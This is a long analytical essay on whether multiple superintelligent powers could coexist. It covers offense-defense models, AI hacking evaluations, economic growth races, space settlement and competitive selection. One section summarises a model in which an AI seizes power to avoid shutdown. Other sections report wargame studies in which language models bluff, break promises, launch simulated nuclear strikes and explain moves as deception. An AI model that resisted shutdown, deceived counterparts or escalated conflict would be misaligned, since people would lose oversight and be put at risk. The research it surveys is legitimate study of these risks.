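Developers could build separate AIs with compatible ways of bargaining, or build one AI together. Torges leaned toward a joint system, especially in a close race, because it would have no rival to bargain with and the developers would find it harder to back out. OscarD's March 2026 argument against having two camps also supports a joint system. But the developers would have to agree on the system's goals and run a shared organization, which could be particularly hard for competing governments. Torges knew of no case in which rivals had merged to solve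 this kind of coordination problem, and said they usually agreed on common standards instead.

An agreement to build compatible AIs would need less policing, since a developer that broke it would risk harming itself too. The developers would still have to settle whose standard to use. Torges suggests, among other things, requiring companies to test each new AI against existing ones in a closed environment, so that later developers adapt to the first. He acknowledged that this could make the race worse, because the first developer would set the terms.

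## Whether a balance of power lasts once it is reached

Even without a treaty, several powers might continue to coexist because none can defeat the others. People who expect this often confuse three claims. The weakest is that nobody is fighting now. A stronger claim is that the balance restores itself, so a power that pulls ahead soon loses its lead. The strongest is that the balance is permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, but nothing restored their balance when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

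### The balance between attack and defense

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attack is easier, states feel more threatened by each other and have more reason to strike preventively.

Others doubt that easy attack always makes things worse. Fearon suggested in a 1997 draft that it makes war riskier, which might deter leaders who dislike risk. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. In the moderate case, states must arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. States may be better off on average than in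 the moderate case, but even a quick, less destructive war could permanently end a balance of power.

The balance can also reverse as both sides invest more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a model of software flaws. Suppose a system has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker can still use an average of A × (10 − D)/10 flaws. The last column below is for a modified model in which the defender fixes only 40% of the flaws it finds.

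| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, if the defender fixes all it finds | Flaws the attacker can use, if the defender fixes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

In the original model, more effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. If the defender fixes less than half of the flaws it finds, more effort on both sides always helps the attacker.

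Ground invasions follow the same pattern. An attacker facing a thinly held border can mass its troops at a weak point. In one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples, the attacker can strike at any of ten points and must outnumber the defender two to one at that point to break through. If the armies are equal, no attack succeeds once each side has half as many troops as could usefully fit along the whole border.

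The reversal happens if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and a fully covered point is safe. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80% chance of hitting it, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 200 out of 1,000. This is bad for cities but may help preserve a balance of power, since a weaker power can still retaliate if enough of its missiles survive a first strike. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defenders have a better chance of filling the air with drones, which can hover and coordinate.

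The model of software flaws assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but AI systems that write a lot of code may keep adding them. It also assumes the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

### Hacking tests in 2026

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards,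 no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Progress has still been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a much easier network built by the AI Security Institute, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. But these models can't break some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the hardest ones.

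Which side AI favors also depends on how fast defenders fix flaws, and software makers are fixing them at a record pace. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in October. But a fix protects only those who install it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

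So for now the real world looks more like the last column of the table, in which defenders know about many flaws they haven't fixed. One of the agency's senior officials had warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). This may be temporary, because a superintelligent power could perhaps rewrite its most important software and install fixes everywhere within hours. It could also keep its nuclear weapons off any network.

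### When one power grows faster

A balance can also fail without any change in weapons. Suppose two powers start out equal, and one grows by 40% a year and the other by 30%. The faster-growing power is 2.1 times as strong as the other after 10 years and (1.4/1.3)²⁰, or about 4.4, times as strong after 20, even though the slower one has grown 190-fold by then.

Whether the slower-growing power is still safe depends on whether its safety comes from absolute or relative strength. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, if it has fixed every flaw in its software and can fully man its border, a rival able to spend 4.4 times as much is no more dangerous. If it has to shoot down most of its rival's missiles, the ratio between their resources matters a great deal. The slower power may also attack before the gap grows too wide.

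With more than two powers, the others can unite against the leader. If one of four equal powers grows by 40% a year and the rest by 30%, it takes about 15 years to become as strong as the other three combined. An alliance formed before then could restore the balance. But each of the three would rather leave the other two to confront the leader, and the leader can try to keep one of them out of the alliance by offering it concessions.

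### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In the example above, the two growth rates differ for no stated reason. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explains why a lead might widen by itself. Once AIs and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth may then keep speeding up, and a larger economy will grow faster than a smaller one.

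He illustrates this with the formula Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. The table uses starting sizes of 60 and 40, with k = 1/600.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so physical limits would have to slow it down before then.

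Davidson considers several objections. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so a country with less than half of world output couldn't outgrow all the others if they traded with each other. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks leading in AI could take it above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs, but the cost might not last long if economies were doubling every year or faster.

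Davidson takes copying more seriously. Countries that are behind can steal or imitate what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories abroad, where most of the world's workers and machines are. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on a forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects stopping the spread to be easier once AIs do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets.

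Copying is therefore one of the main forces that could restore a balance of power, though secrecy makes copying less effective. Military responses are another, but Davidson deliberately leaves them out. Rivals could see a country cutting off trade and might threaten sabotage, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

A temporary lead could also become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. If technology has limits, a leader with 90% of world output will eventually reach them, and the others will catch up. But if the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others will match its technology and still have far fewer resources. So it matters a lot whether the powers are in balance when large-scale expansion into space becomes possible.

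### A second transition

Bostrom's second transition, in which the first superintelligences invent a much better kind of AI, could upset a balance of power that had lasted until then. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote his example of how a modest lead can become decisive. Suppose human-level AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its progress, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead will finish three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

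Established powers might be harder to surprise. They would have arsenals, spies and superintelligent advisers, and might make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology may also be close to its limits by then, with few big surprises left. But Bostrom pointed out that even a short lead could then be enough to upset the balance.

A balance of power can be permanent only if the risk of a breakthrough that destroys it keeps shrinking. If that risk stays at 5% per decade, the chance that the balance lasts a thousand years is about 0.6%. If the risk starts at 5% and halves every decade, the balance has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

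### War across interstellar distances

Distance gives little protection within the solar system, but it might protect powers in different star systems. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. A fleet traveling there at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years, and the defenders could see it coming for almost 38 of them. The fleet would have to carry its own fuel and slow down on arrival, while the defenders could use the resources of a whole star system.

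Larger territories may also be easier to defend. A power that doubles the radius of its territory has about eight times the resources but only four times the border. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, it is closer to having enough to cover every point of attack, though its reinforcements have farther to travel.

Attackers may have the advantage because destroying a target is easier than conquering it. An object launched from about four light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about two weeks after the light from its launch. Each kilogram of it would carry as much energy as 130 million tons of TNT. Planets move predictably, so an attacker could aim years ahead. Defenders might protect themselves by spreading out across many small habitats that change course at random, but they would have to do this before they knew of any attack.

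Distance also makes it hard to notice when a rival is pulling ahead. If a power 4.2 light-years away began doubling its strength every year, it would be about 18 times as strong by the time its neighbor saw the growth begin. This delay matters less if technology has stopped advancing and every power already uses all the resources within its reach.

### Racing to attack or defend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether several AIs survive long enough to form a balance of power in the first place. In their simplest model, the leading AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival prepares a defense as soon as it can. The leader wins if the time it needs to attack is shorter than the rival's lag behind the leader plus the time the rival needs to prepare its defense.

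If attack and defense each take days but the rival is months behind, the leader almost always wins. Using one such set of guesses, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein estimate at least a 92% chance of a single winner. If an attack takes about 30 units of time, defense takes 3 and the rival is 15 units behind, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

The hacking tests show why such times are hard to estimate. In its 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in hacking ability, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Both gaps are much longer than five hours, but the simple model doesn't therefore predict that today's leader could already disable everyone behind it. An attack in the model disables the victim permanently, which is very different from breaking into one undefended network.

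In later versions, the AIs consider their chance of winning before they attack. Suppose victory is worth 1 to an AI, leaving its rival alone is worth 0.5, and a failed attack is worth 0.4. The AI will attack if its chance of winning is above about 17%. If retaliation makes a failed attack worth 0, the AI will attack only if that chance is above 50%.

Having more rivals also discourages the leader from attacking, because it has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each of ten rivals and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating them all is only 35%. If all ten run the same vulnerable software, that chance could stay close to 90%.

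Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less likely in these models, whereas in bargaining models uncertainty about strength can cause war. The results differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the AIs don't bargain, so uncertainty can't prevent a deal. They justify this assumption by arguing that the leader could accept concessions and still attack later, which is true only if the leader can't commit to not attacking.

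The contest in these models also has only one round, and a completed defense works against every later attack. But a second transition could make old defenses useless and restart the race, so surviving the first round doesn't show that a balance will last.

### Whether one aggressor can unsettle everyone

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) conjectures that a single AI with nothing to lose by trying to seize power could destabilize a whole group. In its strong form, the conjecture is that any equilibrium with such an AI present would involve some conflict. The paper doesn't prove this, and extrapolates it from a model of one AI and one human authority that might shut the AI down.

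In that model, an AI gets 1 unit of value per period for as long as it runs, and values each period 99% as much as the one before. If it faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 to it. Seizing power is worth 99 minus whatever value the AI loses in the attack, and it will attack if that loss is below about 49. The humans can foresee this and will try to shut the AI down first.

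The result depends heavily on the assumptions that a takeover always succeeds and that somebody threatens to shut the AI down. If a takeover attempt uses up 1 unit and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the AI needs a chance of success above about 52%, which it might not have against several strong rivals. If nobody threatens to shut it down, cooperating is worth 100, and the AI has no reason to attack even if attacking uses up nothing. However, the model leaves out anything the AI might gain by taking its rivals' resources.

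An ambitious power may therefore keep the peace because the others would probably defeat it. The conjecture is more plausible for a power that overestimates its chances or is willing to gamble. The others might contain such a power if together they were much stronger, but the weapons they built to do so would also threaten each other. Where attack is easier than defense, an arms race against one aggressor could turn into one among all the powers.

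## How AI systems behave in simulated negotiations and crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, companies and fishing boats to see how they bargain and fight. The experiments show how some real AI systems behave when they have to deal with each other, though none of these models is a superintelligence and the conflicts are only simulated.

### Bluffing

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which AI models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. Every turn, each side announced what it meant to do and privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

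GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements on 75% of turns, Claude's on 72% and Gemini's on 50%. Claude was most reliable when it chose milder actions, matching its announcements 84% of the time. With actions of middling severity, around the first use of nuclear weapons, it exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adapt to it.

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it built a reputation for doing less than it threatened, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the last turn. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this.

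The deadline may not explain the change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models read that whichever side hesitated would be annihilated. Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the two effects. The models' private explanations often describe deception, but a written explanation isn't always the real reason for an action.

### Keeping promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six standard games. In one, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. In another, a lake's fish stock collapses if the group catches too many. The models saw everyone's promises before acting and faced no penalty for breaking their own. They broke them in 56.6% of cases, mostly without mentioning it in their written reasoning. However, the researchers had assigned the promises,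 so the models had not chosen to make them.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by letting GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each of 126 set-ups 20 times. In groups made up of a single model, the share of broken promises ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. Claude kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke 62% in one where somebody has to volunteer to accept a smaller reward so that the whole group benefits. In the restaurant game, it broke all its promises in the first round but only 6% in the second.

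Breaking a promise can help the other players. In the restaurant game, Llama broke 98% of its promises, mostly by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left everyone better off.

In groups that mixed different models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk, so some consistently earned more than others. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. This supports Torges's worry that AIs from different developers may bargain in incompatible ways, though the models had only ten rounds to learn and no way to make a promise binding.

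### Making and carrying out threats

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated conflicts. The newer models Payne tested did too. In 95% of his games, at least one side chose an action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. This figure overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher-ranked actions are threats.

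Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level threats and strikes that Payne counted. No model chose any of the eight actions that concede something. The mildest action any model chose was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

The scoring explains much of this. Whichever side escalates further takes territory in proportion to the gap, and wins if it takes enough. Since one side's gain is always the other's loss, there is no bargaining range, and conceding only moves a side closer to defeat. The game therefore can't show whether models would find a deal that both sides prefer to war.

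Payne's game also includes random accidents that replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because a model chose it and twice by accident. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne's use of the accident rule.

League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their models led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In two versions of the game, the models set their own aims and avoided war, even after one side got extra nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

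One possible explanation is that the aims a game sets matter more than any tendency in the models. Another is that the models' training data is full of writing about coercion and nuclear strategy. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list.

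Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt the surrogate goals described earlier (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026). In their example, a business's AI must respond to a rival's threat to burn $100 just as it would to a threat to spend $100 on negative ads about the business.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and compared how models responded to the two kinds of threat. Training the model further on examples worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. So did a three-step method in which the model spotted a threat to burn money, translated it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then answered that threat without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects.

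So developers may be able to give a model a surrogate goal without changing much else about it. But the additional training used GPT-3.5, which is very old, and the scenarios fixed the threats in advance. The experiment didn't test the hardest part of the proposal, because no rival had to check whether the goal was real or decide which threat to make.

### Reaching deals that waste nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) has the simplest test of whether models can avoid a wasteful war. Each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The best result for a player is to attack while the others do nothing. Peace comes next, then a war in which everyone attacks, and the worst result is to be attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played each version of the game 20 times.

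| Version | Games that ended in war, out of 80 | Wars that began in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 52 | 51 |
| The same, with public messages | 34 | 33 |
| Three players | 65 | 59 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 80 | 60 |

In Chupilkin's study, just telling the models that they could send messages seems to have made them more peaceful. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by letting players signal and reciprocate, but players could read each other's messages only from the second round on, and the whole drop in wars came in the first.

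A third player makes war more likely even if nobody behaves differently, because one more player might attack. But the models' behavior also changed. None of Claude Sonnet's games in the basic two-player version ended in war, compared with 30% of its three-player games. GPT-5 had the highest rate of war, at 96% of its games across all versions.

Starting these wars may have been reasonable. Attacking guarantees that a player avoids the worst outcome, and the models had only a ranking of the outcomes, which isn't enough to determine whether a long peace was worth the risk. This resembles Powell's first-strike problem, in which two sides may fight even though both would prefer peace.

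Models do better when they can make binding agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families in games where each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. According to a summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), all the models did so when nothing discouraged it. Contracts and mediators did more to sustain cooperation than repeated play or reputation. Software can enforce a contract inside a game, but rival powers would have to build their own enforcer.

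Simulations also commonly test how models share resources. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of models use a resource that renews itself unless they take too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve it, and that better reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation in related experiments. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) notes that talking reduced overuse in GovSim, but that the simulation left out military conflict, so no model could seize the resource by force.

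Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*) came closest to testing program equilibrium, in which each side's program can read the other's before acting. They first asked models whether each of 239 short programs would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. An error rate above 10% would be far too high for powers whose survival depended on the answer, though current models would probably do better.

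They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play two games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the arms race example. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take their opponent's coins. They told some versions of the model to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, and the model could rewrite its program ten times per run.

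The deceptive programs didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated evolution by making the types that scored well more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximizers displaced both. So even complete transparency didn't guarantee cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma results may also partly reflect the training data, which contains a lot of writing about good strategies for that game. The programs were also short, which made them much easier to read than a neural network.

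Models can sometimes find efficient deals. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) compared model-negotiated contracts with the best possible ones. When chance played no part in the outcome, several of the negotiated contracts were at or near the point where neither side could gain without the other losing.

The largest tournament, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions people had written and refined. It found that warmth, dominance and planning all affected an agent's performance, as they do for human negotiators. These results are better evidence about which instructions work than about how an AI would bargain on its own.

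### How far the results carry over

The percentages in these experiments don't measure how likely superintelligent powers are to fight. A model can go from no wars to constant war when one sentence of the rules changes, as Claude Sonnet did when the rules stated the number of rounds. The models may also launch imaginary missiles because that is a normal way to win a strategy game. A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it would with real weapons.

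Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues against using language-model wargames to inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. One concern is that a model may decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. He thinks the games are useful for finding faults in AI advisers, and the current evidence seems strongest for this use. A government that asks one of these models for advice in a crisis should worry about how much the answer depends on the wording of the question.

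The results are weaker evidence about mature superintelligences. The players in Payne's and Chupilkin's games can't prove how strong they are or bind themselves to peace, and Fearon's theory predicts that rational players may fight under those conditions. Superintelligent powers might have much better tools for proving their strength and committing to peace. The success of contracts in *CoopEval* suggests that such tools would help, but none of these experiments tests whether powers that can bind themselves would rush into incompatible commitments.

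A more informative experiment would use a game that has a bargaining range. Two models, each with private information about its own strength, would divide a prize, and a war would destroy a known part of it. Researchers would score each model on what it ended up with, whether or not it beat the other. They would then add tools one at a time, starting with verified disclosure and binding contracts. If the argument for a quick bargain is right, these two tools should eliminate most of the waste from war. Next, researchers would let each model commit to a demand before seeing the other's. If Kokotajlo is right about commitment races, some of the waste should return.

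Parts of this design already exist. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies how much a buyer and a seller know about each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models with ideally rational bargainers and counts losses from delay as well as failed deals. Neither paper lets the players go to war.

The experiment would also need many more games, about 200 of each version, to reliably tell a 10% war rate from a 20% one. Claude Sonnet stayed peaceful in all 20 games of Chupilkin's basic version, but that result is compatible with a true war rate of up to about 14%. Researchers should vary the wording and the players' aims, and pair models from different developers. They could make the stakes more real by having the models bargain over computing time they need for actual work. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the waste shrinks as models become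 more capable.

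## Losses from competition without war

Rival powers can avoid war for centuries and still waste most of what they have, because each must keep using resources to stay level with the others. Competition can also change the powers until nobody remains who wants what they were originally competing for.

### Spending to win a prize

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Even the winner doesn't get its spending back. A rival that spends x while the others together spend S expects to gain x/(x + S) − x. Spending slightly more raises its chance of winning at a rate of S/(x + S)², so it keeps adding until that rate falls to 1, where the expected gain from extra spending only equals the amount spent. If all rivals spend the same amount and the total is T, then S = T(n − 1)/n. Substituting this into S/T² = 1 gives T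 = (n − 1)/n.

| Rivals | Share of the prize they burn together | What each gains on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% |

Each rival would have had the same chance of winning if they had all spent a hundredth as much.

The waste also depends on how much outspending a rival improves the odds of winning. If spending twice as much gives four-to-one odds, two rivals together spend as much as the whole prize is worth. If it gives odds of only about 1.4 to one, they spend a quarter of the prize's value.

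In an arms race, the prize is whatever the stronger side could take. Countries today spend only a few percent of their income on arms, which fits the model if they expect to keep most of what they own whichever side is stronger. Two powers that could each lose only a tenth of their wealth would together spend 5% of their combined wealth on arms.

Resources in space are different because nobody owns them yet, so powers can compete for all of them. If two powers with incomes of 100 each compete for a prize worth 1,000, each would like to spend 250. Neither has that much, so each spends its whole income, and their people get nothing until the contest ends.

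### The race to settle space

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled what such a race would do to settlers. They send out "seeds", which are probes that land at an oasis such as a star, grow a colony there and launch more seeds. He made four main assumptions:

- Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, since it would be hard to enforce a claim against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.
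- Colonies act independently, and they either differ in what they want or can change.
- The settlers have spread for long enough that selection determines who is at the front.
- Technology has stopped improving.

Under these assumptions, the settlers at the front are the ones who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever most of the original settlers wanted. They launch huge numbers of seeds, and on average only one from each oasis survives to start a new colony.

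Colonies will also put vast resources into making their seeds tougher. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives a trip, and the danger is the same at every point. Making the seeds twice as tough halves that danger and raises the survival rate to one in a million, so a colony would use up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire. The settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth and mostly leave what would take too long to exploit. A region they passed through long ago could still contain vast unused resources. He thought this might explain why we see no aliens. Slower settlers could follow and use the leftovers, but if they moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would reach only about half as much space.

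Every rival in the contest for a prize would welcome an agreement to spend less, but in the race through space an agreement has to come early, because the settlers who would have welcomed one fall behind and are no longer at Hanson's frontier. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era".

Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so they go through many generations. Probes that cross very long distances would need only a few. Wei Dai raised another doubt in a 1998 email exchange, asking whether large regions would need to hurry only at their borders and could leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said it would take a model to settle the question.

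### Selection against what people value

Competition could remove things people value without anyone leaving Earth. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could happen once minds are software. In one, minds hire specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their decision-making, because minds that do everything themselves can't compete. The result might be an enormously productive economy in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. In the other, minds stay conscious, but those that do dull work all the time outcompete those that make time for friends and games.

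Bostrom considered whether play and art might survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. He thought advanced minds could prove their abilities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them.

A power that spends some of its income on enjoyment can fall behind a rival without getting poorer. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth, which grows by 20% a year if they reinvest all their income. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a tenth of its income on living well, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. After a century, the second power is 15 million times as rich as it was at the start, but the first is 5.4 times as rich as the second. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if the gap kept widening, because the first power would take resources that could have supported good lives. He also doubted that the weaker power could protect its property forever.

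One power among several can't protect conscious minds from competition by subsidizing them and taxing outsourcing, because it would lose ground to rivals without such policies. It may foresee this and drop the policy long before its rivals overtake it. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. He claimed only that we have no good reason to be confident that the bad outcomes aren't the default, not that they are.

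Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as a historical parallel. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Almost everyone ended up farming, though nobody had chosen this for humanity. Assadi suspects that we underrate such competitive pressures because we live in an unusual period, with income far above subsistence and technology changing too fast for the most competitive way of life to take over. Both conditions could end if growth reaches its limits.

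### Losses that nobody wants

People can also lose something they all still value. The blogger Scott Alexander called such situations multipolar traps in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who turns off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1. The others earn less than he does unless they copy him, and if they all copy him, they all earn nothing.

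Andrew Critch's 2021 post on multipolar failure describes how competition without war could end in disaster with no single culprit. In one of his stories, companies automate everything, including management, to keep up with competitors. They trade more and more with each other and eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. No single AI seizes power. Shutting down one company would change little, because others would take over its business. Nobody would be in charge of the whole process, so a power that wanted to stop it couldn't simply negotiate with a leader.

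*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose leverage over governments and companies. These institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to serve people. A loss of influence in one area can also spread to others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their money to influence politics. This could happen inside every power even if the powers kept their treaties with each other.

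Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) adds the possibility of drift. AIs that start out caring about people will keep learning from each other and revising their opinions. Even if these changes are random, almost all of them will make the AIs care less about people.

Each of these problems needs a different solution. The fish farmers need a rule that somebody enforces, and they would all vote for it. People who have lost their leverage need rights that don't depend on being useful. Drift may be the easiest to fix, since Assadi suggests it may be possible to reset an AI to an earlier state. But somebody would have to notice the drift and still want to undo it.

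### Competing now and enjoying it later

A patient power might avoid much of the loss from selection. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the first argument of this kind that he knows of. A power that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can race just as hard as one that only wants to spread, and start creating those lives when there is nothing left to race for. Its probes only need to carry some extra instructions. If these slow a probe by one part in a trillion, it will be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

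The expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end. A tiny handicap would be decisive in an endless race, but it need not be in a finite one. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact until the race ends. The patient power would also waste less toward the end, since it would have no reason to burn the last galaxies.

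A power could still enjoy some of its income during the race, as long as it spent a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed share. In the earlier example, if each power starts with 100, a tenth of the first year's income is 2. If the second power spends 2 every year, it will always be at least 90% as rich as its rival. A fixed number of people could therefore live well throughout the race without making the power much poorer than its rival, but a population that copied itself freely could not, because its spending would grow with its numbers.

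This reply may be wrong to assume that good values handicap a power only through the resources it uses for enjoyment. A power that values expansion for its own sake would burn a whole galaxy to go slightly faster, even if this left nothing for anyone to enjoy. It has no fragile humans to protect and doesn't consider whether its methods are cruel. It also wouldn't want an agreement to slow down, because it doesn't regard the burned resources as wasted. If attack is easier than defense in space, its patient rivals could never safely stop arming.

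The other powers might try to prevent anyone from creating such minds. Bostrom thought this could require a completely static society that banned individual experimentation and enhancement, which he considered undesirable in itself. He preferred to change what society rewards so that minds with good lives can compete.

### Limits among a few powers

A few large powers are more likely to limit competition than many small ones. If three owners split the thousand fish farms equally, each would have about 333. Turning off one filter would save an owner $300 but cost that owner $333 in lost fish, so all three would keep their filters on without any agreement. With ten owners, turning off a filter would cost its owner only $100 in lost fish, so the owner would profit from doing it.

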